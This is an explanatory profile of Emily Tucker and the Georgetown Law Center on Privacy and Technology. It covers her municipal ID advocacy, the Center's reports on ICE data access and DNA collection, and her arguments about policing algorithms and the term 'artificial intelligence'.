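# Emily Tucker: from immigrant-rights lawyer to director of Georgetown's privacy center

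## Education, immigrant-rights work and the move to Georgetown

Emily Tucker is a lawyer and the executive director of the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law in Washington, DC, a research and advocacy group that investigates and opposes surveillance by governments and companies. For about ten years before joining Georgetown, Tucker worked with grassroots groups that opposed the detention and deportation of immigrants. Part of that work concerned what local officials record about residents and whether US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants, can get those records. The Center's later reports on the surveillance of immigrants examine the same questions nationally.

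Georgetown Law's biography of Tucker lists a bachelor's degree from McGill University, a master's in theological studies from Harvard Divinity School and a law degree from Boston University, but gives no dates. Tucker then spent a decade as a "movement lawyer", according to the biography, a lawyer who supports the campaigns of organized communities through lawsuits, legislation and advice. The community group sets the goals, and the lawyer works out which legal tools might achieve them. The biography describes Tucker's campaigns as opposing the criminalization and surveillance of poor communities and communities of color. Tucker already ran a privacy center when that description appeared, so it may overstate how much of the earlier work concerned surveillance.

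### Detention and local policy

Tucker was policy director of Detention Watch Network, a national coalition against immigration detention, and later joined its board. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), immigration authorities detained 202,000 people in 2002 and 429,000 in 2011. The ACLU backed the network's "Expose and Close" campaign to shut ten of the worst ICE facilities. It is unclear what part, if any, Tucker played in the campaign, because the ACLU credited the network as a whole and Georgetown Law lists Tucker's job title without duties or dates.

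Tucker next became senior staff attorney for immigrant rights at the Center for Popular Democracy (CPD), a national organization that works with community groups and unions on state and local policy. Georgetown Law credits Tucker with helping to build and win campaigns on sanctuary cities, police reform, language access, non-citizen voting and publicly funded deportation defense. The ways a deportation can begin help explain how several of these issues are connected.

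When police arrest someone, perhaps for driving without a license, they take fingerprints at the jail, which sends them to the FBI to check for a criminal record. The FBI passes the prints to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, which compares them with immigration records. If ICE wants the person, it can send the jail a detainer, a request to hold the person for up to 48 hours past the normal release time so that agents can make the arrest. Detention and an immigration court hearing may follow even if the prosecutor drops the original charge. The Fair Punishment Project's report on sanctuary cities also begins its account of the "deportation web" with the local arrest. Some localities go further and sign 287(g) agreements, under which ICE deputizes their officers to enforce immigration law. The Trump administration has rapidly expanded these agreements, which the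 National Immigrant Justice Center argues against in *NIJC testifies at congressional hearing on dangers of local police colluding* (2026).

A sanctuary policy is a state or local rule that limits cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. It may bar police from asking about immigration status, or bar a jail from holding anyone for ICE unless a judge has signed a warrant. It does not stop the fingerprints from reaching the federal government, so ICE may still learn of the arrest, but ICE cannot as easily take custody of the person at the jail. These policies do not always work. In *Testimony* to the New York City Council, the public defender organization Brooklyn Defender Services warned that unlawful information-sharing and expansive city databases can still lead to people being deported.

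The Center for Popular Democracy's *Publications* page lists a December 2018 toolkit on publicly funded deportation defense, a joint project with the National Immigration Law Center and the Vera Institute of Justice. Immigration court is civil, so the government does not have to appoint a lawyer for someone who cannot afford one, though it must for a poor defendant facing prison. When a city or state pays for a lawyer, it does not change immigration law, but it gives a person with a valid claim to stay a better chance of presenting it.

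### Municipal identity cards

Tucker's best-documented advice is on municipal ID, an identity card that a city issues to residents whatever their immigration status. The Center for Popular Democracy published two reports on these cards, a survey of existing programs called *Who We Are* (2014) and a guide for cities called *Building Identity* (2015). Neither names an individual author, but Tucker mentioned having written reports that helped in the development of more than a dozen programs, in a statement quoted in Hudson Valley News Network's *Poughkeepsie Becomes Second City in NYS with a Municipal ID*. An opinion piece under Tucker's name, *Why Cities Around the Country Should Adopt Municipal ID Programs* (2015), also shares whole sentences with the guide.

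The card usually shows a photograph, name, address and date of birth. City offices and police accept it as proof of identity, and residents may also be able to use it at libraries, clinics, schools or banks. It does not give the holder any immigration status, and it is not valid for boarding a plane.

New Haven, Connecticut, issued the first municipal ID card for general use. According to the Center for Popular Democracy's survey, thieves there knew that undocumented residents could not open bank accounts and kept their wages in cash, and these residents became known as "walking ATMs". Victims were reluctant to call the police, who might ask for identification. In 2006 a robber stabbed a resident, Manuel Santiago, to death after Santiago had cashed a paycheck, and local advocates pressed the city harder for a card. On June 4, 2007, the aldermen approved the Elm City Resident Card by 25 votes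 to 1.

Two days later ICE raided the Fair Haven neighborhood and detained 32 people. Yale Law School later obtained federal documents showing that several agencies communicated regularly about the card before the raids, though the Center for Popular Democracy acknowledged there was no hard proof of a connection. That summer an anti-immigration group requested the names of all the cardholders. According to the center's guide, the group meant to give them to ICE. The city refused, and Connecticut's Freedom of Information Commission upheld the refusal, citing violence and threats against immigrants.

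To issue the card, a city has to collect names, addresses and often foreign documents from people who have good reason to avoid the federal government. If the city keeps copies, ICE might want them, and the city cannot be certain who will run ICE in five years.

New York City had done this. Its program, IDNYC, was by far the largest in the country, and the city kept copies of applicants' documents, such as birth certificates and utility bills, for two years. Outsiders needed a subpoena to see them. According to CPD's guide, written in 2015, some local advocates already thought the database was vulnerable to federal litigation. The worry became urgent after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The city stopped keeping new copies and prepared to destroy the old ones, and two Republican state legislators sued to prevent the destruction. In April 2017 a judge ruled that the city could destroy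 the copies (Fifield, 2017, *Cities, states try to protect immigrants' data from federal officials*).

Tucker's advice in that article was "ICE can't get data that you don't keep." Tucker thought ICE was unlikely to obtain a list of cardholders, but people might believe it could, and a program that few people join does not work. This argument is sensible because it does not depend on predicting what a court or a federal agency will do. Fear was already affecting policy. Tucker told Fifield that some cities had delayed their plans or were proceeding more carefully, and Philadelphia was still studying how to protect applicants.

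CPD recommended that a trained clerk examine the applicant's documents at the counter and hand them back immediately. The application form would ask only for what the program needs. Few employees would have access to the database, and the city would not link it to any other. The ordinance would forbid officials to disclose anything about applicants, including the fact that they applied. Tucker also wanted cities to offer museum memberships and shop discounts with the card to attract people who already had a driver's license. This was partly to avoid stigma, but it would also protect privacy, because a name on the list reveals very little if many citizens carry the card.

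Poughkeepsie, a small city in New York's Hudson Valley with a Republican mayor, adopted much of this. Its council voted unanimously for the cards on July 9, 2018 (New York Immigration Coalition, *Victory! Poughkeepsie Advocates Secure Municipal IDs For All*, 2018). Nobody Leaves Mid-Hudson, a local membership group, had campaigned for them for months and also donated the printing equipment (Hudson Valley Press, *Poughkeepsie Approves Municipal IDs*). CPD consulted with advocates from the city, according to YES! Magazine's *U.S. Cities Issue IDs to Protect Undocumented Immigrants*. Tucker reviewed the legislation and said in a statement carried by Hudson Valley News Network that it should be the "gold standard" for the country.

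The ordinance (City of Poughkeepsie, 2018) bars the city from keeping originals or copies of the documents applicants present. To catch duplicates, the city keeps each cardholder's name and date of birth and the card's number and expiration date. The preamble would also let it keep the photograph, but the operative clause doesn't include it. A federal agent who obtained the list would learn cardholders' names, but not where they lived or what passports they held. The city could promise to fight disclosure in court only "to the maximum extent possible under the law".

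Other cities have made similar choices. Providence, Rhode Island, tells applicants that its clerks view documents without collecting copies. New Orleans erases everything as soon as it has printed the card, according to a July 2025 Biometric Update article, *New Orleans ID emerges as national test for municipal autonomy*. That leaves even less to hand over, but it presumably means the city can't check for duplicates as Poughkeepsie does.

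Keeping few records can make police work harder. Edward Mullins, president of New York City's police sergeants' union, testified in the New York lawsuit that the stored documents could help officers find a suspect through old addresses or relatives. He was right, but the documents could help ICE in the same way, and a city cannot easily allow one use while preventing the other. Matthew O'Brien of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, told Fifield that federal agents should get whatever local records they legally can, and that immigrants who apply for such programs should know the risk.

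Fraud is harder to judge. CPD found almost no suspected fraud in any of the existing programs, including those in New Haven and San Francisco, which had run for years without keeping copies. It reported only two suspected cases among more than 100,000 applications in New York, but New York was still keeping copies then, so that figure cannot show how well a city would detect fraud without them.

The drawbacks for cardholders are clearest in banking. Oakland, California, offered a card that doubled as a prepaid debit card, and about two-thirds of its first 3,000 or so holders used that feature, despite a monthly charge and a fee for each purchase. But banking rules required the company behind the card to keep copies of applicants' documents for five years. CPD concluded that the convenience was probably not worth the loss of privacy in most places, and advised cities to persuade banks to accept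 an ordinary card instead.

Poughkeepsie shows how uncertain that alternative is. Tucker had written in the 2015 opinion piece that municipal ID removes a series of barriers, including the lack of a bank account, "with a single stroke". Two days before the city issued its first cards in June 2019, managers at two banks there told a reporter that they would not accept them, according to Mid Hudson News' *Poughkeepsie to launch municipal IDs on Friday* (2019). A council member said nobody from the city had contacted local banks about the cards. Better preparation might have helped, and the managers gave no sign that thin record-keeping was their reason. But cashiers in New Haven had also often turned down the Elm City card, according to a study that CPD summarized in its own survey.

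The card is also less useful when police suspect a crime. Poughkeepsie's police chief told Mid Hudson News that officers would accept it in minor encounters, such as a breach of a city ordinance, but would want further proof of identity, possibly fingerprints, if they suspected a crime. ICE commonly learns of arrests through fingerprints, so the card helps most when it keeps an encounter from leading to fingerprinting. Showing the card can also draw attention, which no rule about databases would prevent. In June 2018 Pablo Villavicencio, an undocumented immigrant from Ecuador, showed a New York City card while delivering pizza to an army base. ICE detained him, and he spent 53 days in jail, YES! Magazine reported.

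### Georgetown

Tucker moved from CPD to Georgetown Law as a teaching fellow and supervising attorney in its Federal Legislation Clinic, a course in which lawyers supervise students' legislative work. Alvaro Bedoya, a former chief counsel of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, had founded the law school's Center on Privacy and Technology in 2014 to expose what he called "the color of surveillance", the unequal effect of surveillance on immigrants and people of color. He also directed the Federal Legislation Clinic for a time, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Alvaro Bedoya*. This link between the clinic and the center may well explain how a deportation lawyer came to run a privacy center, though that explanation appears in neither Bedoya's profile nor Tucker's biography.

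Laura Moy, a specialist in technology law, became the Center's executive director in 2018, and by August 2019 she had left to direct another Georgetown clinic, according to Georgetown Law's *New Faculty* (2019). In 2021 President Joe Biden nominated Bedoya to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices (JD Supra, *Privacy Expert Alvaro Bedoya Nominated*). Tucker was executive director by March 2022.

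Tucker was also a 2021 Soros Justice Fellow. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy, divided $1.5 million among 17 people that year, with stipends of $57,500 to $127,500 for full-time projects of 12 to 18 months. Tucker's project was to educate the public about the harm of replacing mass incarceration with mass surveillance, and to support efforts to challenge it. When an ankle monitor replaces a cell, for example, the authorities still control where the person goes and now collect a continuous record of it. Tucker's project started from that harm, though many reformers would count the change as progress because the person sleeps at home.

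Georgetown Law's faculty profile describes Tucker's writing as a critique of "carceral technology" from an "abolitionist" perspective. Carceral technology is Tucker's term for technology used to police, detain, imprison or deport people, such as ankle monitors and face recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to suggest who it shows. An abolitionist, in this sense, believes that policing and imprisonment should be replaced rather than improved. Municipal ID had been a more modest project. Tucker told YES! Magazine that such programs were, if anything, on the conservative side of pro-immigrant policy, and their success depended on police officers agreeing to honor a card.

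## The Center's investigations under Tucker

The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law carries out long investigations and then campaigns on what it finds. According to its website, being part of a university gives it the time to do this. Truthout's short biography, *Emily Tucker*, describes the program Tucker leads as "exposing and opposing" surveillance by governments and companies. In letters requesting records from state agencies, the Center's staff described it more mildly, as a "think tank" that wants to advance the field of privacy policy and train law students. Wang, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reprinted a sample of these letters in *American Dragnet*. The difference may have more to do with the audience than with Tucker, since the letters also asked officials to waive their fees.

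The model for this work was *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), by Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle. They sent records requests to more than 100 police departments and estimated that half of American adults were in a database that police could search with face recognition. The two large reports on immigrants that the Center published under Tucker also use obscure government records to estimate how many people a surveillance program reaches.

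### American Dragnet

*American Dragnet*, published in May 2022, argues that ICE has become a domestic surveillance agency. Nina Wang, Allison McDonald, Daniel Bateyko and Tucker wrote it, credited in that order, but it is unclear who wrote which parts. Harrison Rudolph led the research, which took two years and involved about a dozen other people, including students. Some of the research probably predates Tucker's time as director.

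Wang and colleagues sent more than 200 requests under public records laws. They asked every state's department of motor vehicles (DMV) about face recognition and about sales to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. They asked 60 municipal utilities about customer records, and asked DMVs and state police how often ICE searched their databases. The replies totaled more than 9,000 pages, including emails. One DMV employee in Vermont was so helpful that an ICE agent proposed making the employee "an honorary ICE officer".

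The Center went through 108,873 ICE transactions from 2008 to 2021 on USAspending, the federal government's public spending database, to find out what the agency was buying. Researchers first picked out surveillance contracts by hand, then trained a model on those to flag others, and checked each one it flagged. The surveillance contracts totaled about $2.8 billion, and annual spending rose from about $71 million to $388 million. One $3,000 contract from 2008 gave ICE access to face searches of Rhode Island's license photos, roughly six years before the earliest searches the Center had known about.

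The $2.8 billion figure is rough because it counts money ICE committed rather than money it paid, and because the contract descriptions are often too vague to show what ICE bought. It also includes ankle monitors, which fall in the largest category, geolocation, at $1.3 billion. These monitors track people ICE has already found, so the total does not show how much ICE spent on surveillance of everyone else.

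Most of the report is about how ICE finds people. In February 2020, ICE agents arrested José Santos Quintero Hernandez at his home in Rockville, Maryland. He had lived in the country for decades and had never dealt with the police. The agents said they had found him through his new driver's license.

Maryland, 15 other states and Washington, DC, let undocumented people apply for driver's licenses. ICE can access license records in three ways. An agent can email a DMV employee, sometimes with a photograph to run against the whole license database. An agent can also search many states' records directly through Nlets, a network that law enforcement agencies use to share data. Or ICE can pay a data broker such as LexisNexis, which buys records from DMVs.

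A state that blocks one of ICE's routes to driver records may leave others open. Washington State's licensing department cut ICE off from its driver database after The Seattle Times exposed the practice in January 2018. But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could still search license records through a state police system, and its searches there rose from about 400,000 in 2016 to 1.1 million in 2019. Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that DHS switched routes. ICE itself made only about 68,000 of the 2019 searches, however, which weakens that inference. The rest presumably came from other parts of DHS, such as border officers. Still, ICE's searches show that the governor had not ended its access to license records.

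A 2017 Oregon law barred state agencies from giving out addresses for civil immigration enforcement, and ICE's direct requests to the DMV fell from 40 in 2016 to none in 2019. But early in 2020 the DMV signed agreements to sell its records to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main brokers that supply ICE with driver data. New York protected drivers' data better. Its law led the state police to cut off ICE's searches through Nlets, and its DMV forbids companies that buy its data from passing it to ICE.

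Utility records took a longer path to ICE. When someone signed up for electricity, the company might share their address with the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange, which phone companies had set up to warn one another about customers who did not pay. The credit bureau Equifax ran the exchange's database and supplied names and addresses to Thomson Reuters, and ICE paid to search them. No company confirmed the whole chain. The researchers pieced it together from marketing documents and Justice Department filings, and noticed that Thomson Reuters and the exchange both advertised over 400 million records from more than 80 companies. This is good circumstantial evidence, and none of the companies denied the chain when The Washington Post published the findings in February 2021.

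Wang and colleagues estimated that ICE had used face recognition to search the license photos of 32 percent of adults and had access to the license data of 74 percent. They also estimated that ICE could have learned the new addresses of 74 percent of adults when they connected a utility or phone line, and that it tracked cars in cities that are home to 70 percent of adults.

These figures count a person as scanned if ICE ran anyone's photo against a database that held theirs. The 70 percent are people who live in cities where ICE could look up license plate sightings, including people who don't drive. The license figure includes states that let ICE search Nlets only for purposes other than immigration enforcement. Without those states, the number of drivers falls from 194 million to 146 million.

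Wang and colleagues recommend that Congress make far fewer people deportable. They advise states first to collect less data, as Tucker had advised cities to do with municipal ID cards. Collecting less is harder for a DMV, since a license needs a photo and the state needs an address, so they also propose strict limits on sharing the data.

ICE did not respond to a request for comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immigration officials created network that can spy on majority of Americans* (2022). The clearest result of the research came before publication, in October 2021, when the utility exchange told Equifax to stop selling customers' names and addresses. The Center attributes this to its own disclosure to The Washington Post, campaigning by the advocacy groups Just Futures Law and Mijente, and pressure from Senator Ron Wyden. But by then ICE had replaced its Thomson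 Reuters subscription with a contract with LexisNexis, which advertised utility records on 210 million people from sources it did not name.

The Center also worked with the immigrant rights group CASA and Georgetown's Federal Legislation Clinic on a Maryland law that bars officials from sharing driver data for immigration enforcement without a warrant. Legislators overrode the governor's veto in December 2021. Tucker had been a supervising attorney in the clinic and may have worked on the bill.

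The Center re-released the report three years later. In the *Foreword, May 2025*, the Center acknowledged that it had no updated findings but said it was confident that ICE could now reach a much higher percentage of people through driver and utility records. This is a guess, and it could be wrong for utilities, since the exchange had stopped selling its data. The Center was also much gloomier about politics than in 2022, when it had hoped to provoke changes in policy. It now called the hope of being saved by such changes "soothing nonsense".

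### Raiding the Genome

The Center's next large report on immigrants, *Raiding the Genome* (Glaberson, Tse and Tucker, 2024), concerned the collection of their DNA. It begins with a young man from Mexico, called Fernando in the report, who was waiting under a tent in Brownsville, Texas, where US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers were processing people who hoped to enter the country. An officer scraped the inside of his cheek without explanation. When Fernando asked why, the officer said CBP was collecting his DNA. Fernando was too afraid to ask what would happen to it. Tucker is again the last-named author, after Stevie Glaberson and Emerald Tse, and six other people contributed to the research.

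CBP or ICE sends a sample like Fernando's to the FBI. The FBI's laboratory turns it into a profile, which can identify a person but does not currently reveal traits such as ancestry or a risk of certain diseases. The profile goes into the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), the national database that police use in criminal investigations. It is stored in a "detainee" index, part of a larger index labeled "offender". Police anywhere in the country can then search for a match with DNA from a crime scene, even if the crime happens years later.

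The FBI also keeps the swab itself, which contains the person's entire genetic code, indefinitely. Relatives share much of their DNA, so future tests on these samples could expose people who have never been swabbed. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Law enforcement collected over 1.5 million people's DNA since 2020*, Tucker pointed out that the government needs DNA from only a fraction of a population to put everyone in it under broad surveillance.

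The legal authority dates from 2005, when Congress attached the DNA Fingerprint Act to a popular bill on violence against women. The act let the attorney general collect DNA from people under federal arrest and from foreigners in federal detention, even those not accused of a crime. A 2008 Justice Department rule made collection compulsory but let DHS skip people when it lacked the resources, and DHS skipped most of them. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed that exception.

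The detainee index held 28,594 profiles in December 2019 and 1,507,715 four years later. By December 2025 it held 3,345,692, according to the Center's web page for *Raiding the Genome*. That was more than 17 percent of the offender index, compared with about 0.2 percent before the rule changed. The FBI's public statistics do not separate detainees from convicted offenders, so the Center got many of its figures from Sara Huston, a researcher at Northwestern University who follows the database.

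The evidence on how officers take the samples is weaker. DHS officials declined to discuss the program in detail, and records requests produced little, so Glaberson and colleagues relied on interviews with several people who had given DNA and with lawyers who work with migrants, and described their findings as preliminary. Some of the lawyers' clients had thought the swab was a COVID-19 test. Lawyers at the border also thought in 2024 that CBP was swabbing nearly everyone. Federal auditors had found a much lower rate for fiscal 2022, when CBP took DNA from about 634,000 of the nearly 1.7 million people it encountered, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*, published in August 2026. Some of the people it encountered were exempt, and CBP had also run short of collection kits.

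Refusing a DNA swab is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. In 2024 the researchers found no prosecutions for it, but Biometric Update reported that the government has since begun prosecuting people. WIRED's *ICE Collected Nearly 1 Million People's DNA Last Year* describes a criminal complaint about a man whom ICE arrested at a probation appointment in Waco, Texas, in March 2025. According to the complaint, several officers in turn told him to open his mouth.

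Glaberson and colleagues argue that the program violates the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed police to take DNA from people they had arrested for serious crimes, largely because it accepted that DNA, like fingerprints, helps identify a person in custody. A judge can review whether police had probable cause for those arrests, but no judge routinely reviews whether an immigration officer had good reason to detain someone. Zaretsky had already warned in *DNA Collection in Immigration Custody and the Threat of Genetic Surveillance* (2021) that the 2020 rule might be the first to require the government to permanently keep DNA on a wide scale from people it had neither arrested for a crime nor convicted.

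The Justice Department answers that a swab is a routine identification procedure. That position became harder to defend after the Center obtained internal correspondence from March 2025 in which an ICE attorney wrote that the "primary purpose" was to build a national DNA database for solving crimes. That is a reasonable goal, and a larger database probably does solve more crimes, but the same reasoning would justify swabbing everyone in the country.

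The Center has kept adding to the report. *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025) used CBP's own records to show that officers took DNA from US citizens during the Biden years. The Center's press release, *New analysis reveals Customs & Border Patrol took DNA* (2025), put the number at more than 2,000, while Reason (2025) gave a range of 1,947 to 2,131. The 2005 act covers citizens under arrest, so the total doesn't show how many of these swabs were illegal. The Center also complains that CBP agents follow no discernible principle in choosing whom to swab.

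According to Biometric Update, the Center also found that CBP had sent the FBI DNA profiles of 492 children under 14 in the 13 months to January 2026. The youngest was four. DHS had said in documents that routine collection started at 14. It attributed the children's profiles to a separate program that checks whether adults and children are related, but did not explain why the profiles were in a criminal database.

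The Center estimates that ICE added nearly 920,000 DNA profiles in 2025, or more than 2,500 a day. It reached that figure by taking the detainee index's growth that year, about 995,000 profiles, and subtracting the roughly 75,000 samples that CBP was known to have submitted. The estimate may well be too high. The FBI had a backlog of 1.8 million samples at the end of fiscal 2024, and until then most migrants' DNA had come from CBP, so many of the profiles added in 2025 could belong to people CBP had swabbed a year or more earlier. DHS did not address the estimate when WIRED asked about it.

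None of this has slowed the program. Glaberson and colleagues called on the Biden administration to halt it and delete the profiles, and on Congress to repeal the relevant part of the 2005 act, though they thought both unlikely. The index kept growing under Biden, and on January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to carry out the act in full. Senator Wyden cited the Center's research in a July 2025 letter to DHS and the Justice Department (Wyden, 2025). The Center has also sued over the program, joined by the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights, according to The Independent.

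Four citizens sued after agents allegedly took their DNA during protests outside an ICE facility in Broadview, Illinois. George Retes, a citizen and army veteran, is challenging the collection of his DNA after agents detained him in a raid on the California cannabis farm where he worked as a security guard.

### Face recognition and other subjects

The Center has also published *Cop Out*, on automation in the criminal legal system, and *Whole Worker Surveillance*, on the monitoring of workers, but it has returned most often to face recognition. Clare Garvie, who had co-written *The Perpetual Line-Up*, was the sole author of *A Forensic Without the Science*, published in 2022 while Tucker was director. Garvie argued that nobody had shown face recognition to be reliable as police use it.

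A detective usually starts with a picture from a security camera, which may be dark or blurred. Facial recognition software compares it with a database and returns a list of the faces that look most similar, even if the person in the picture may not be in the database. An analyst then chooses the face that seems right. A laboratory test of the software can't measure how often this whole process picks the wrong person, because it leaves out the analyst and often doesn't use poor images.

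Police departments commonly describe the result as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence, but that evidence may depend on the lead. If a detective shows the chosen photo to a witness, the witness sees someone the software selected for resembling the culprit. Witnesses are unusually likely to pick out an innocent person who resembles the culprit, so the identification is weaker confirmation than it seems.

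## Tucker's arguments about policing, the term "artificial intelligence" and constitutional law

In *Deliberate Disorder*, a 2022 essay for the N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change, Tucker argues that even a perfectly unbiased policing algorithm would be undesirable. This objection has little to do with reliability, whereas Garvie criticized face recognition because nobody had shown it to be reliable, a criticism that better software could in principle answer.

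### Algorithms and policing

Tucker thinks critics and defenders of police software both wrongly assume, when they argue about bias, that the subjectivity of human judgment is something to overcome. Critics often complain that the software repeats the prejudices of the people who build and use it, and defenders may reply that engineers can reduce the bias.

An algorithm, whether a computer or a person carries it out, can run only if its terms have fixed definitions. Fixed definitions do no harm in baking bread or designing a foundation, where the task is a matter of measurement. To use an algorithm in policing, though, someone has to fix what counts as a transgression and which transgressions justify state intervention. Tucker regards these as questions of justice, which a community can never settle permanently and has to keep deliberating about. In her view, policing can be more than "mere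 brutality" only when police work is itself a way of deliberating about what policing should be, and no algorithm, however fair, leaves room for that deliberation.

Suppose a city's software sends patrols wherever it predicts disorderly conduct. An officer who finds teenagers playing loud music on a corner can consider whether the police should get involved at all, but the software can't, because its designers settled that question when they decided which incidents to count.

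Tucker's inference that fixed definitions end deliberation is weak. Statutes also contain fixed definitions, and legislatures debate and amend them. A city council could debate every year what its software should count. Tucker could reply that some deliberation has to happen on the street, because that is where a definition turns out to fit badly. This is plausible for an officer deciding whether to arrest a homeless man for trespassing, but much less so for a speed camera.

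Tucker also wrote that nobody in the scholarly literature had yet called an unbiased algorithm undesirable. That is doubtful, because the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that computers could make judicial decisions but should not, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. Weizenbaum was writing about judges and psychiatrists, so Tucker may still have been the first to make this argument about police. The book *Algorithms and Autonomy* also goes beyond bias, examining predictive policing and risk scores in sentencing as threats to personal autonomy.

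Algorithms might serve abolitionist ends, which is a harder problem for Tucker. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, accepts that prison and policing do grave harm that reform cannot cure. It also cites evidence that cutting both across the board increases serious crime. It proposes ranking people by predicted risk, releasing those with the lowest risk first, and stopping at the point where crime would start to rise.

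The estimate for people awaiting trial comes from an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York cases. Judges there had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, a group with a rearrest rate of 62.7 percent. Letting the algorithm decide whom to jail could have cut pretrial jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The lowest estimate, 18.5 percent, assumes that every defendant the judges jailed would have committed a crime if released. Nationwide, those reductions would mean 185,000 or 82,000 fewer people in jail.

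The figures for parole are larger. New York's parole boards released about 20 percent of the people eligible, and a second algorithm could have released 80 percent without adding to crime. If the people the boards kept in prison were twice as dangerous as the researchers estimated, the algorithm could still have released about half.

The article estimates that New York police could make 88 percent fewer street stops and still find just as many weapons. A third algorithm had picked out 6 percent of past stops that accounted for most of the weapons found. The article assumes that police could find the rest by stopping an equal number of equally risky people they had previously missed. Its cautious estimate, a 42 percent cut, avoids that assumption, but the remaining stops would have turned up only 90 percent of the weapons. The article also suggests that police could stop patrolling at least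 half of city blocks and that cameras could replace nearly all traffic stops.

These numbers come mostly from simulations using past New York data, and *Abolition by Algorithm* acknowledges that no jurisdiction using risk scores has achieved reductions on this scale. It attributes this to badly designed policies and, probably, outdated algorithms. The traffic proposal would also replace police stops with cameras that watch every driver, which is close to what Tucker opposed in her Soros fellowship project.

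Tucker's point about definitions applies here. Rearrest measures what police choose to pursue as well as what people do. Holding crime at its present level is also a choice, and a city might reasonably accept slightly more shoplifting in return for far fewer prisoners. No algorithm can make that choice for the city. But once residents have decided, there seems little reason for software not to help carry out the decision, especially when the alternative is a parole board whose choices seem almost unrelated to risk. Prolonging the deliberation seriously harms anyone it keeps in jail.

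The two sides might still disagree, because they have different views of what deliberation is for. *By Any Means*, in the Yale Law Journal, treats democratic deliberation as one possible means to better crime policy and judges it by its results. Tucker sees it as part of what makes policing legitimate at all, so no projected number of prisoner releases could fully make up for losing it. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a middle position, letting judges use risk scores but saying that judges must be free to disregard them. *Abolition by Algorithm* would sometimes make an algorithm's recommendation binding, which is incompatible with Tucker's argument.

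The essay is also less plainly abolitionist than Georgetown Law's description of Tucker's work suggests, because discussing how policing could become more than brutality leaves open the possibility that some policing might be worth keeping.

### Giving up the term "AI"

On March 17, 2022, the Center announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) explained the decision through a reading of the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

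Turing proposed an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Tucker thinks Turing meant to get rid of the question of intelligence altogether, though most readers take the game as a test of machine intelligence. Turing called "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and expected that by the end of the century people would talk of thinking machines without being contradicted.

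Tucker argued that this second prediction had come true, though the first had not. Journalists and scholars now routinely wrote of machines "judging", "deciding" and "learning". Tucker's reading slightly oversimplifies Turing. She says he never offered the game as a version of the original question, but Bender points out that Turing called the two "closely related".

Tucker believes the language changed mainly because technology companies marketed the term "artificial intelligence", and cites Meredith Whittaker's account of what followed AlexNet, an image-recognition program that appeared in 2012. Companies relabeled methods that needed large amounts of data as AI and sold them as scientific breakthroughs. Tucker thinks the novelty was enormous processing power applied to enormous datasets, which companies could collect because governments had failed to regulate them. Governments also wanted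 the surveillance that these products offered, and could buy it with little public scrutiny.

Tucker thinks a vague, impressive word suits both the seller and the buyer because it discourages people from asking what they have bought. Tucker drew on 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues. Participants worried about whether a predictive algorithm had "good data" but seemed not to realize that someone had built the algorithm. Some saw its predictions as a kind of divination. If people think a machine is smarter than they are, they may not look for an official to blame when it gets something wrong.

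The Center adopted four rules for replacing the banned terms. Its staff would describe a technology and how it works as specifically as possible. They would say when a company or government agency kept that information secret. They would name the companies that make and spread the product. And they would attribute actions to the people who build or use a technology, never to the technology itself, so "machine learning" might become "machine training".

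One of Tucker's examples is the sentence "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits". Under the rules, it would instead say that states have contracts with ID.me, a company that matches applicants' faces using Amazon's Rekognition software. Someone who loses benefits can do more with the second version because it identifies two companies to question and a contract that a public records request might uncover.

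There is a decent case for keeping the common term. Artificial intelligence is a research field with its own journals, and with conferences that go back to 1969, as Bender notes, though Bender also thinks the phrase was a marketing term from the start. A legislator who wants one rule for many kinds of system needs a general word, and so does a person who hears that "AI" rejected their application and wants to find out what to do. The Center still publishes on "face recognition", presumably because people know the software by that name, although "recognizing" is on Tucker's list of words that make machines sound as if they think.

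Bender warns that discussions of AI without a working definition risk incoherence. This warning suggests that a writer could use the term, define it and then name the company, which is a milder remedy than Tucker's.

The first rule has also become harder to follow. Face-matching software does one job, so a short description is enough. Bender objects that the label "AI" makes separate, purpose-built systems look like a single flexible one, which is a fair objection for face matching and chess but less so for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Abolition by Algorithm* notes that GPT-4 could already write code and pass the bar exam, and "software trained to predict text" gives a reader little idea of that range.

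It is unclear how strictly the Center has kept to its decision. The main titles of its later reports on immigrants, workers and the criminal legal system avoid all three terms, but titles are weak evidence. Tucker described the change as a "creative practice" rather than an attempt to create taboos, so occasional use of the terms would matter little.

### Machines that pass for human

Tucker wrote in 2022 that there was "no indication that we are close" to a computer that people reliably mistake for a human being. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment in which people reliably mistook a computer for a human.

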